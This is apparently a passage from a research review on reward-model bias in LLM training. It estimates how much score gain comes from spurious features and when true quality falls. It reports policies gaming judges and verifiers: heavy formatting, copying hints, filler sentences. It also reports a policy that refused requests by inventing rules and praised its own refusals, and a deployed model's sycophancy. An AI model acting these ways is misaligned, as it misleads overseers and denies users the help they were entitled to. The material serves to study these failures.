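This protects much better against rare tricks than against habits that grow gradually. A policy that usually writes three bullets will sometimes write five, and once five is normal it will sometimes write eight. Each step is easy to find, so training can reach answers with a hundred bullets even though the reference policy would almost never have written one.

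## What share of the gain has gone to the bias in experiments?

The calculations so far assumed known values of Q, F and b. In an experiment, researchers usually see only how much the total score rose, and must work out how much of the rise came from bias.

### How to measure the share

Suppose training raises the average number of bullets per answer from 3 to 15 and adds 0.8 net correct statements per answer. If each bullet earns 0.1 points, the score rises by 2.0 points. Bullets account for 1.2 of those points, so the true bias share is 60%.

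The most direct way to find this share is to rewrite the trained policy's answers without bullets, keep the content the same, and have the judge score them again. Removing all 15 bullets lowers the score by 1.5 points, which suggests a share of 75%. That is too high because the original policy's answers had bullets too, and rewriting both policies' answers corrects this. A harder problem is that a rewrite removes only the features the researcher thought of, so any other bias will look like quality. The rewriter is usually another language model, so it may also improve or damage the content by accident.

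Researchers can avoid rewriting by comparing the two policies' answers only where they have the same number of bullets. Any remaining difference in score can't come from bullets. But this method counts any quality that normally comes with extra bullets as part of the bias's share. If each extra bullet tends to come with 0.05 more correct statements, 12 bullets account for 0.6 of the 0.8 statements gained, and the measured share is 90% instead of 60%. The comparison also becomes impossible after heavy training if the original policy almost never wrote 15 bullets.

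Training a policy on the feature alone shows how much of the usual gain in score the bias could produce by itself, which is more than it contributes when the judge also rewards quality. In the normal model, a feature-only run with the same KL divergence achieves bσ_F/σ_S of the ordinary gain, which is the square root of the bias share. At the crossover, a run that rewarded only bullets would achieve 71% of the gain, as would one that rewarded only quality.

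*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) used both matching and feature-only training to study length bias. In its experiments, longer answers accounted for most of the gain in reward, and a reward for length alone reproduced most of the improvement from ordinary training. Both results could overstate the bias, since longer answers may also be more informative. By the square-root rule, a length-only run that achieved 80% of the usual gain in score would indicate a bias share of only 64%.

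If a program can check the answers, researchers can compare the rise in the judge's score with the rise in accuracy. The difference includes every kind of error, so it is an upper limit on the share of the gain due to any one bias.

Some check from outside the training run is necessary. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove that a complete record of training, including every prompt, answer, score and gradient, can't show whether any approved answers are wrong, because the run would have produced the same record either way.

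### Rewriting the trained policy's answers

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small policy with GRPO on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The only reward came from Skywork, a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. On problems from AIME 2025, the mean reward rose from 0.246 before training to 0.641 afterwards. When they reworded the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics, the mean fell to 0.472. The wording therefore accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 points gained, or 43%.

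Most of the other 57% didn't reflect quality either, because the policy's accuracy never rose above about 4% during training. Skywork's score is supposed to estimate the chance that a solution will succeed, so 4% accuracy justifies at most 0.04 points, or a tenth of the gain. Nearly half the gain must have come from something that remained after the rewording but didn't produce correct answers. Tiwari and colleagues describe the policy's reasoning as elaborate but flawed.

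The 43% may be slightly too high, because the comparison doesn't include reworded solutions from the original policy. In a separate test on ordinary solutions, rewording lowered the scores from a larger version of Skywork by an average of 0.02. Subtracting that would reduce the share to about 38%.

The same test suggests that an audit before training can greatly underestimate a bias. Rewording lowered the scores of the trained policy's solutions by about eight times the seemingly negligible effect of 0.02 measured before training. Some of the difference may come from using two different sizes of Skywork. But training also favors whatever wording the reward model overrates most, and that wording may be rare in ordinary solutions.

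A second process reward model, designed to find the first mistake in a solution, failed completely. Within 100 training steps, the policy reached the maximum reward by writing only a sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no mistakes, but accuracy fell to zero.

Su (2026), in *When the Judge Gets Played*, reversed the rewriting test by adding the suspected feature to answers that lacked it. Su had trained each of four models with four mixtures of rewards, and one of the 16 runs gave a strange result. In that run, GPT-4o compared a small model's answers to factual questions with reference answers, and GRPO rewarded the ones it marked correct. After about 400 steps, the share marked correct suddenly rose, even on SimpleQA, a set of questions that Su hadn't used for training. By the end, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the model's SimpleQA answers correct, up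 from 5.3% before training. But only 6.7% of the answers contained the reference answer, down from 8.0%. The model had started to use headers, bullets, bold text and sections labelled "Key context".

Su then asked GPT-4o to add similar formatting to the original model's answers without changing their content. This raised the share marked correct from 5.3% to 17.3%. Formatting alone reproduced 12 of the 26 points gained in training, or 46%. When GPT-5 did the reformatting, it reproduced 57% of the gain. The rest may have come from details of the trained model's style that a general instruction to add structure didn't reproduce. On the training dataset, reformatting the trained model's answers lowered their score by 4 points, so the model's own style seems to have suited the judge better.

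Noise in the judge doesn't explain the result. When Su repeated the grading five times, at least 95% of the answers got the same grade every time. But a strong model may add correct facts to a weak model's answers while reformatting them, which would exaggerate the effect of formatting. Su also didn't see the behavior again after giving the judge simpler instructions, so this run doesn't show how often such a bias comes to dominate.

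### Adding a known bias to a reward model

*From Lists to Emojis* comes closer to a controlled experiment, because the team created the bias themselves. They first trained a reward model on comparisons that contained no lists. Given two answers that differed only in whether they used a list, it preferred the list 51% of the time. They then added comparisons in which the content was identical and the label always favored the list. When these made up 0.14% of the data, the preference for lists rose to 71.5%. At 0.7% it was 77.5%, and doubling that share raised it only to 79.5%. For bold text, a 0.7% share raised the preference from 57.5% to 88%.

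The added comparisons contain no information about quality, so the extra preference they create is independent of quality by design. Most other studies have to assume this independence.

The team then used a reward model with both biases to train an 8-billion-parameter policy in three ways. The first two used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of answers by making the better answer more likely and the worse one less likely. In offline DPO, the original policy wrote all the answers before training began. In iterative DPO, the latest policy wrote new answers for each of three training rounds. The third method was PPO, which also learns from the current policy's answers.

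| Policy | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists | Length-adjusted win rate | School mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% |

Bold text increased much more when the policy kept generating new answers, which fits the feedback expected when training samples from the updated policy. Offline and iterative DPO used the same number of reward model scores, so more data doesn't explain the difference. After one round on a third of the prompts, iterative DPO produced about as much formatting as offline DPO did with all of them. The evidence for lists is weaker, because PPO produced only slightly more of them than offline DPO.

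The results also show that a preference measured on pairs poorly predicts the effect of training. The reward model preferred bold text 83% of the time and lists 80% of the time, but iterative DPO multiplied the odds of bold text by about 100 and the odds of a list by only 3.4. In ideal training, equal bonuses would multiply the odds by the same factor if neither format was related to quality.

Best-of-n had a milder effect on a different model that already used a lot of formatting. With the same reward model, bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9% of answers as the number of candidates increased, and lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. Both formats also became more common with a reward model whose training data contained neither, so removing formatted examples didn't remove the bias.

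These figures measure how much the feature changed. The experiments didn't separate the gain in reward into parts, so they don't show what share came from the bias. Some of the gain probably came from better quality, since win rates and mathematics scores rose together under both versions of DPO. But the win rates may include some of the same bias, because GPT-4 is the judge and they are adjusted for length but not for its preference for formatting.

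### More approval without more correct answers

In several recent experiments, almost none of the gain in the judge's approval came from better answers. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied language models that judge answers without a reference solution. Moya and colleagues deliberately introduced a flaw into a verifier, a program that approves or rejects each answer. The table compares their results with Su's unusual run. For Su, "correct" means the answer contained the reference answer.

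| Experiment | Approved before | Approved after | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Su, GRPO, tested on SimpleQA | 5.3% | 31.3% | 8.0% | 6.7% |
| Zhou, self-play on school mathematics | 71.6% | 93.8% | 20.9% | 20.2% |
| Zhou, best-of-16 on programming | 47% | 88% | 27% | 29% |
| Moya and colleagues, GRPO on digit puzzles | 69.5% | 99.4% | 30.5% | 2.2% |

Only best-of-16 increased the number of correct answers, and that increase accounts for about 5% of the rise in approval. Various errors account for the rest, but not all of them fit the additive model.

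In Zhou's self-play experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote several answers to each problem and judged them itself. Zhou then used DPO to make the approved answers more likely than the rejected ones. Zhou turned off the model's step-by-step thinking to keep accuracy low. To check that the self-judging was responsible for inflated approval, Zhou repeated the training but rewarded exact matches to the correct answer. Accuracy then rose by about three points, and approval wasn't inflated.

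The wrong answers that gained approval were shorter on average than the wrong answers approved before training, and they weren't padded or heavily formatted. Their structure was clean, but the arithmetic was wrong. Other judges also approved more of the policy's wrong answers after training. A Llama model's approval rate rose from 48% to 57% and a Gemma model's from 76% to 92%, so the policy hadn't merely learned one judge's quirks.

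The judge seems to have simply failed to check the answer here, and the additive model describes that badly. Before training, the judge approved about 96% of correct answers and 65% of wrong ones. Approval of correct answers could hardly rise, so the error grew almost entirely on wrong answers and wasn't independent of quality.

A failure like this one can do the most damage when the policy is usually wrong, even though a small bonus overtakes quality soonest when the policy is nearly always right. Zhou proves that approval can exceed accuracy by at most 1 minus the accuracy. When the model could reason step by step and was right 84% of the time, approval exceeded accuracy by only 9 points after self-play, compared with 74 points in the low-accuracy experiment.

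Best-of-16 produced a similar result on programming problems without any training. A 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems, judged them itself and kept one it approved of. The chosen programs were hardly more likely than a random one to pass hidden tests of whether they worked, even though approval almost doubled.

Moya and colleagues' digit puzzles are an even clearer case of a failed judge. Each answer had 12 digits, but the verifier checked only the last two. The prompt contained a hint in which only the last two digits were right, so copying it earned the same reward as solving the puzzle, not just a small bonus. The team first trained a small model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and failed answers, then ran GRPO for 20 rounds without a KL penalty.

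Equal rewards don't explain why correct answers almost disappeared. Ideal training would have multiplied the probabilities of correct answers and copied hints by the same factor. If every prompt had started with the same mixture of answers, about 44% of answers would have been correct, rather than the actual 2.2%, by the time the verifier approved nearly everything.

Moya and colleagues explain how errors can get ahead. Let p be the share of answers that the verifier approves, and q the share of approved answers that are wrong. For correct answers, approved errors and rejected answers, let s_G, s_H and s_N be the directions in which changing the model's parameters most increases the log-probability of each group. Under idealized training, the log of the ratio of errors to correct answers grows at the rate

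p(1 − p) · [(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q·|s_H − s_G|²]

The first term is positive if the changes that make correct answers more likely than rejected ones also make errors more likely than correct answers. The second term is never negative and increases with q, so errors that are already common tend to become more common. In simulations with a simple policy, correctness rose throughout training when errors made up 10% of approved answers at the start, and fell throughout when they made up half.

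Copying probably spread faster than solving because it works the same way on every puzzle, while solving requires the model to apply each puzzle's rules to six digits. In all five repetitions, approval rose while correctness fell.

### When the check has the same weakness

Open-ended writing has no answer key, so researchers often use a stronger judge to measure quality. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. The team used a 120-billion-parameter model as the standard of quality, trained smaller judges to imitate its scores, and then trained policies with GRPO on the smaller judges' scores.

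When the smaller judges scored answers without reasoning first, most policies eventually got scores from them close to the maximum of 9, while their scores from the large judge fell. Agreement between the judges on ordinary answers hadn't predicted this. The largest of the small judges had an agreement of 0.88 with the large one, where 1 is perfect.

When the smaller judges had learned to reason like the large one, the policies' scores from both judges rose. Liu and colleagues read 100 answers from one of these policies and found that it consistently refused the user's request, invented a rule that forbade it, and added a favorable assessment of its own refusal. A researcher who treated the large judge's score as a measure of quality would have wrongly concluded that bias supplied very little of the gain.

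The trick also fooled a different model, GPT-4.1, which preferred this policy's answers to those of a stronger baseline model about 90% of the time on a public test of creative writing. A second judge can therefore miss a bias or failure that it shares with the first, even if the two come from different developers.

Luck also affects whether a policy finds such a weakness. Liu and colleagues' policies improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps before their scores rose sharply. When Zhou repeated the self-play experiment with a Gemma model, approval rose clearly in three of five runs and not at all in the other two. A single run in which the policy finds no weakness is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe to train against.

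### Cases in deployed models

Developers have described two similar problems in models that millions of people used. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025 made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

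The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the explanation quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI says that this signal is often useful but that the changes weakened the influence of its main reward signal. Both effects can increase the bias share, and two modest changes can together bring a reward close to the crossover. In an invented example, the spread of the bonus for agreement is 0.3 times that of quality, for a bias share of 8%. If the new reward doubled the spread of the bonus while the weight on quality fell by 30%, the ratio would rise to 0.86 and the share to 42%.

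According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI's offline evaluations didn't detect the problem. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users responded well in comparison tests. If users tend to approve of flattery, these comparison tests have the same bias as a reward based on user ratings. When Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models for sycophancy, they found a similar bias in some of them.

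The second case was less harmful but fits the additive model better. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, used more and more metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures. OpenAI traced much of the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which unintentionally gave these metaphors high rewards. A goblin metaphor rarely makes an explanation more or less correct, so the feature was probably close to independent of quality.

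The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* cites OpenAI figures showing that mentions of goblins rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and that the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions. Nerdy responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

OpenAI found that creature metaphors also increased by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the personality, even though the reward applied only to answers written with it. OpenAI suspects that a feedback loop helped, because later training may have reused answers that contained the metaphors. This is evidence that a habit can spread between prompts, which the one-prompt formula leaves out.

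These figures count creatures, though, so they don't measure how much of the reward came from them. A memorable verbal habit may have supplied only a tiny share of the total gain. Sycophancy probably mattered more to users, but it is harder to separate from quality because people often want some encouragement.

### The missing controls

Few of these studies establish that the feature they examine is independent of quality. *From Lists to Emojis* does so in its list and bold comparisons, for the bias the team added. Rewriting tests are meant to isolate the feature by holding content fixed, but how well they do this depends on the rewriter. Independence from quality is hardest to establish for length.

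Even fewer vary b while keeping the policy, the prompts and the measure of quality the same. *From Lists to Emojis* comes closest by comparing reward models with different amounts of added bias. In offline training, the bias added to a reward model affected which format increased most, but those comparisons track formatting and don't show how much quality each policy gained. Zhou's exact-match test removes the judge's errors altogether, so it shows that the errors caused the inflation but not how the inflation would change if the errors were half as large.

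A more informative but fairly simple experiment would use a task with checkable answers, take correctness as Q, and add a known bonus for each bullet to the reward. Researchers would train the same policy several times at each of several values of b, including zero. They would then know both parts of the gain exactly, and could compare the other runs with those at b = 0 to see how much the bias reduced quality. They could also measure the spread of bullets and correctness before training to test whether the variance rule predicts the bias share. Published experiments of this kind are hard to find, so the formulas for the bias share remain better tested for best-of-n with real judges than for reinforcement learning.

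## Does true quality fall once the bias dominates?

True quality doesn't necessarily fall once the bias dominates. It has fallen only if the bias share is above 100%. Between 50% and 100%, most of the gain in the judge's score comes from the feature it favors, but selection still improves the answers. With the exponential bonus described earlier, the bias supplies 63% of the gain at 10,000 candidates, and quality eventually stops rising but never falls.

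El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, similarly distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, where further optimization is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, where it is harmful. Which one occurs depends mostly on how common extreme errors are and on whether the errors depend on quality.

### Independent errors

Suppose first that the judge's error, here the bonus bF, is independent of quality. Gui and colleagues prove that if the error is also log-concave, a larger n never lowers average quality, whatever the distribution of quality. Log-concave means that each extra unit of error makes an answer rarer by at least as large a factor as the previous unit did. Normal and exponential errors both qualify. Such a bonus can account for nearly all of the gain in score without lowering average quality.

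They also work out where quality ends up as n grows, assuming it has a maximum. A very high score can come from a good answer or a large error. With normal error, each extra unit of error is much rarer than the last, so the highest scores eventually come only from the best answers, and quality approaches its maximum. With Laplace error, whose tails are exponential, each extra unit is rarer by the same factor, and quality levels off somewhere between the average and the maximum. With heavy tails, an error of 31 is almost as common as an error of 30, so an extreme score is almost no evidence of quality, and quality falls back to the average for unselected answers.

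The table applies their formula to answers that are equally likely to be right (Q = 1) or wrong (Q = 0). The errors have a scale of 1, the same as the gap between right and wrong. Each entry is the chance that an answer with the given score is right.

| Judge's score | Normal error | Laplace error | Heavy-tailed error (Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
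| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 30 | over 99.9% | 73% | 53% |

Gui and colleagues calculate that 11 candidates is the best number for the heavy-tailed error. Accuracy is about 73% with 11 candidates and falls to about 66% at n = 100, 58% at n = 1,000 and 52% at n = 100,000. Accuracy also falls when a heavy-tailed component affects only a tiny fraction of answers, but the fall begins at a larger n.

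Kwa and colleagues prove matching results for training with a KL penalty when quality has no maximum. If quality and error are independent and both have light tails, the ideal policy's average quality grows without limit as β approaches zero. (An exactly exponential bonus is a borderline case, because the runaway described earlier begins before β reaches zero.) If the error has heavy tails, some policies have an arbitrarily high score and almost no KL divergence, but no more quality than the reference policy. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, but point out that training may well find other high-scoring policies.

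The same division appears in a simpler model of optimization, where a developer accepts any answer that scores above a threshold and keeps raising the threshold. The KL penalty therefore doesn't cause the problem with heavy tails.

Their evidence on real reward models mostly points to light tails. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for ordinary answers were roughly normal, and so were the scores that a smaller reward model, based on Pythia 1.4B, gave to 30,000 strings of random tokens. Starling's scores for random strings were harder to interpret. Light-tailed scores suggest that the error is light-tailed too, but they are no evidence that the error is independent of quality.

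### Errors that are larger on bad answers

Even normally distributed errors can make selection harmful if they vary more among bad answers than among good ones. Suppose half of the answers are right, right answers score one point more on average, and the judge adds 0.1 points per bullet. Right and wrong answers have the same average number of bullets, but the standard deviation is three bullets for right answers and six for wrong ones. The bonus then has a standard deviation of 0.3 points among right answers and 0.6 among wrong ones.

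An answer that scores 1.33 has a 93% chance of being right, but the chance falls to 67% at a score of 2.0 and 4% at 2.5. Right answers almost never have enough bullets to score as high as 2.5, whereas wrong answers occasionally do. As the number of candidates grows, best-of-n therefore improves accuracy at first, but eventually nearly every winner is wrong.

Gui and colleagues prove the general result. If the errors are normal and their variance is largest at one level of quality, the winners' quality approaches that level as n grows. If that level is below average, best-of-n ends up worse than picking an answer at random. Yano and colleagues reach the same conclusion for right and wrong answers with normal scores, and estimate the number of candidates at which the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one:

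n* ≈ exp[(gap in average score)² / (2 · (difference in spreads)²)]

In the bullet example, the formula gives about 260, but it is only a first approximation. A calculation with the exact expected maxima gives about 2,800. If the spread among wrong answers is five bullets instead of six, the exact figure rises to about 4 million, so a small difference in spreads may never matter in practice.

The same thing can happen in training. *Optimal Use of Preferences* describes the effect of a misspecified reward as an extra factor in how training reweights answers of each quality. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows that this factor depends on how the spurious part of the reward varies with true acceptability. In the bullet example, assuming normal distributions, training multiplies the odds of a right answer by

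exp(1/β − 0.135/β²)

Accuracy rises from 50% to 86% as β falls to 0.27. As β falls further, accuracy drops back to 50% at 0.135 and then approaches zero, with no heavy tail involved.

Making a judge more accurate can cause this problem. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality and the judge's error are normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. If the two are independent, stronger selection raises average quality without limit. Suppose the judge then becomes perfectly accurate on every answer more than one standard deviation from average quality. Only middling answers can now get a high score by error, and as selection gets stronger, they soon outnumber the excellent answers among the high scorers. Kwa and colleagues state that average quality falls back to 0. A direct calculation gives a limit of 1, but in either case the more accurate judge limits how far selection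 can raise quality.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives a more extreme example, in which errors are heavy-tailed and tend to be larger when quality is lower. Optimization then drives quality to its minimum. Quality falls faster when the errors have a lighter tail, because an error of a given size then requires an even worse answer.

### Tests on simulated and real answers

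Gui and colleagues simulated all these cases with up to 512 candidates. In their main simulations, true quality always rose with n under normal error and never really declined under Laplace error. Under heavy-tailed error with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, it declined at every tested correlation between score and quality. With 30 degrees of freedom, quality was still rising at n = 512, though in theory it must eventually return to average.

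When the judge's errors varied most on bad answers, true quality fell in four of six simulations, and in the worst one best-of-n did worse than random choice. In one failing case, the judge still ranked about 83% of pairs correctly, so pairwise accuracy is a poor guarantee against this failure.

They then tested 13 reward models on existing answers to five sets of tasks, covering programming, mathematics, science, general knowledge and following instructions, with 32 answers per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations of reward model and task set, the top eighth of answers by score were worse than the average answer. All six involved MBPP+, a set of Python programming problems.

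One of the six, Eurus-RM-7B, showed the classic rise and fall, with accuracy peaking at n = 2 and dropping 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. Three others, including the much larger Nemotron-340B, reduced accuracy from the start. By n = 32, accuracy was below random choice by 16.5 points for Starling-7B, 17.1 for InternLM2-7B and 7.6 for Nemotron-340B.

In a separate test with 256 answers per mathematics problem, four reward models showed no clear decline in accuracy when given both the question and the answer. When one of them, Tulu, was given only the answer, its accuracy peaked at n = 4 and then fell by 6 points. But there was no clear decline when Gui and colleagues kept the usual chat format and masked the question, so the change of format may have contributed to the 6-point drop.

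These results suggest that true quality rarely falls at the numbers of candidates people normally use. They don't rule out a decline beyond 32 or 256 candidates, and they measure only correctness, which leaves out most of what makes an open-ended answer good.

### The rise and fall of true reward

The best-known evidence that quality does fall comes from Gao and colleagues. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter "gold-standard" reward model as the truth. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of these labels. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold-standard score.

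With both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The curves that fitted the gold score were

best-of-n: R = d(α − γd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − γ log d)

where α and γ depend on the proxy. (Gao and colleagues write β for γ, but β is the KL penalty here.) They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and then checked it up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. That makes it a real prediction rather than just a curve fitted afterwards.

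The normal model predicts that gains grow roughly in proportion to d, which matches the first term, but it can't explain the second. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2γ) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If the peak came at 19 candidates (2 nats), for example, the whole gain would be gone by about 8,100 candidates (8 nats).

Reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of improvement or decline, whereas the ideal training described earlier does slightly better than best-of-n per nat. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them at equal proxy scores, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

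Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) argue in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that true reward either rises and then falls, rises throughout, falls throughout, or falls and then rises. Gui and colleagues' more general result allows more changes of direction when the relation between score and quality itself changes direction more than once, which can happen if a test pools easy and hard prompts.

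### Why independent noise can't explain the fall

Gao and colleagues' own identity for the normal case implies that independent normal noise can't produce their curves. Gui and colleagues' theorem rules out every other independent log-concave error, for any distribution of quality. That leaves errors with heavier tails, errors that depend on quality, or both.

Kwa and colleagues favor dependence as the explanation, since the reward models they tested seemed to have light tails. But Gao and colleagues used different reward models, which Kwa and colleagues acknowledge may have had heavy-tailed errors.

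Gao and colleagues' explanation also involves dependence between error and quality. They think optimization pushed the answers outside the range the proxies were trained on, where the link between proxy and gold scores was weaker. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy would learn to reward length. Beyond some length, extra words stop helping, but the proxy still rewards them. The error is then largest on answers that are too long, so it isn't independent of quality.

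The programming results are stronger evidence that errors depend on quality, at least in the reward models that failed there. If two answers have independent errors from the same distribution, the better one must win at least half the time, because the difference between their errors is as likely to favor one answer as the other. Best-of-2 therefore can't be worse than random choice, however heavy the tails are. Three of the reward models did worse than random choice from n = 2 onward, so their errors must have depended on quality.

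Quality can fall even when quality and error are both normal, if the two are dependent. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that selection still improves quality in this case, but they assume that quality varies more than the error does. Once bσ_F exceeds σ_Q, a strong enough negative correlation between quality and error can make quality fall as the score rises.

### When the feature itself lowers quality

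A feature that makes answers worse creates exactly this kind of negative correlation. Suppose each bullet lowers quality by c because it breaks up the explanation. Let A be the rest of quality, independent of the number of bullets. Then

Q = A − cF

S = A + (b − c)F

The judge still adds b for each bullet beyond its worth, so the net effect of a bullet on the score is b − c. If A and F are normal, the change in quality from selection has the same sign as

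Cov(Q, S) = σ_A² − c(b − c)σ_F²

Selection therefore lowers quality only if c(b − c)σ_F² is greater than σ_A². The product c(b − c) is largest when c is half of b, where it equals b²/4, so in this model quality can't fall, whatever the value of c, unless bσ_F is more than twice σ_A. A bias that varies less than that may still waste a lot of selection.

The next table uses best-of-16 with b = 0.1. The number of bullets has a spread of five, so the bonus has a spread of 0.5, which is 2.5 times the spread of 0.2 in the rest of quality.

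| Cost per bullet (c) | Extra bullets | Change in quality | Change with an unbiased judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.2 | +0.13 | +0.35 |
| 0.02 | 7.9 | 0 | +0.39 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | −0.12 | +0.57 |
| 0.08 | 3.9 | 0 | +0.79 |
| 0.10 | 0 | +0.35 | +0.95 |
| 0.12 | −3.9 | +0.79 | +1.12 |

True quality falls most when bullets are moderately harmful. Nearly harmless bullets lower quality little, and when bullets are very harmful, the loss of quality cancels the bonus, so the judge no longer favors them. At c = 0.05, the judge gives 0.69 points for the extra bullets but the total score rises by only 0.57, so the bias share is about 122%.

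Some biases lower true quality much more than this. In Moya and colleagues' digit puzzles, for example, a response that copied the hint could not also solve the puzzle.

### How a steady trend becomes a peak

In the normal version of the shared-cost model, adding candidates or lowering β in training makes the change in quality larger but can't reverse its direction. Quality therefore rises throughout or falls throughout, whereas in Gao and colleagues' experiments it rose and then fell. For that to happen, the balance between gains and losses in quality has to change as selection gets stronger.

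A ceiling is enough for true quality to fall. In the earlier example, half of the answers are right and F is standard normal. If b is instead 0.4 and each unit of F lowers quality by 0.2, the net reward for a unit of F is still 0.2, so the judge picks the same answers as before.

| n | Gain from correctness | Loss from the feature | Change in quality | Bias share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.06 | +0.19 | 37% |
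| 5 | 0.47 | 0.13 | +0.33 | 45% |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.28 | +0.22 | 72% |
| 200 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.61 | −0.11 | 110% |

True quality peaks when the judge chooses among five candidates. By n = 16, nearly every winner is correct, so adding candidates only gives the winner more of the feature the judge favors. At about 200 candidates, the winner is almost certainly correct but no better overall than an average answer.

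The peak happens to be close to the crossover here, but a large bias share doesn't always go with a large loss. If b is 0.25 and the cost is 0.05, the judge picks the same answers as before. Quality peaks at 0.45 above average with seven candidates, and is still 0.35 above average at n = 1,000, where the bias share is 69%.

Harm that increases with F can also create a peak in true quality, as in Gao and colleagues' example of length. Suppose the first few extra bullets make an answer clearer and later ones make it harder to read, so that x extra bullets change quality by 0.06x − 0.005x². The answer is best with six extra bullets, but if the judge adds 0.1 per extra bullet, its score is highest at 16.

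If the number of bullets in the reference policy's answers is normally distributed with a standard deviation of five, ideal training at β = 1 adds 3.2 bullets on average and raises quality by 0.17. At β = 0.3 it adds 7.3 bullets and raises quality by 0.23, which is close to the peak. At β = 0.1 the improvement falls to 0.12, and as β approaches zero the policy settles at 16 extra bullets, with quality 0.20 below where it started. Improvements elsewhere in the answer could outweigh this loss, unless they have already reached their own ceiling.

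## Which changes move the crossover?

A developer can change the judge, the answers it scores, or how strongly selection favors high scores. In the normal case, the bias share depends on the square of bσ_F/σ_Q. Halving b cuts the variance of the bonus, and therefore this squared ratio, to a quarter. If the standard deviation of the bonus is twice that of quality, the bias share is 80%. Halving b lowers the share to 50%, and halving b again lowers it to 20%. After both halvings, best-of-n keeps 89% of the possible quality gain instead of 45%. Halving the spread of the feature or doubling the spread of quality has the same effect on the share as halving b.

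### Taking the bonus out of the judge

One way to lower b is to score answers with only the quality output of the two-output reward models mentioned earlier. In *From Lists to Emojis*, this reduced the preference for bold text from 89% to about 50–56%, where 50% means no preference. If score differences between paired answers are normally distributed and their spread stayed the same, even the 56% figure implies that the average bonus fell by a factor of eight. That would reduce a bias share of 80% to about 6%.

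Separating length from quality is harder, because long answers are sometimes better. Lamparth and colleagues cite a test in which a two-output reward model relied less on length but became less accurate overall. On prompts where people preferred the longer answer, it failed more than twice as often.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, edit finished reward models instead of retraining them. A reward model represents each answer internally as a long list of numbers, h, and calculates the score from that list. The team averaged h over long correct answers and over short correct answers to the same questions. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction p that represents verbosity. They then removed that direction from every answer before scoring it:

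h′ = h − (p · h) p

They tested the edit on five reward models, each choosing among 64 answers per prompt. On general instructions, the average absolute correlation between score and length within a prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. The square of such a correlation is the share of score variance that length can account for. Before the edit, that share was between 0.4% and 3%, depending on the model, so length alone was unlikely to dominate selection.

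The edit raised average accuracy on school mathematics from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of the gain came from one older model, whose accuracy rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. Before the edit, length accounted for about 9% of the variance in that model's scores, far more than in the other models' scores. The edit also lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%.

Fein and colleagues also found that several newer reward models penalize long answers, apparently because their developers overcorrected for a preference for length. A negative b makes the judge select for brevity, and it is no safer than a positive b of the same size because the variance rule squares b.

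### BiasReducer from 16 to 256 candidates

*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) changes only the final weights that turn h into a score. For each of seven features, including length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy, it finds the direction in h that varies with the feature and reduces the weights along that direction. It picks the reduction strength that changes scores most without lowering accuracy on ordinary preference pairs by more than two percentage points. Given a new dataset, it ranks the features by their influence on the scores and applies up to four of these edits.

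In the best-of-n test, the original and edited versions of one reward model chose from the same pools of answers. Claude Sonnet 5 then rated the quality of the chosen answers from 1 to 10 and judged whether they were needlessly long.

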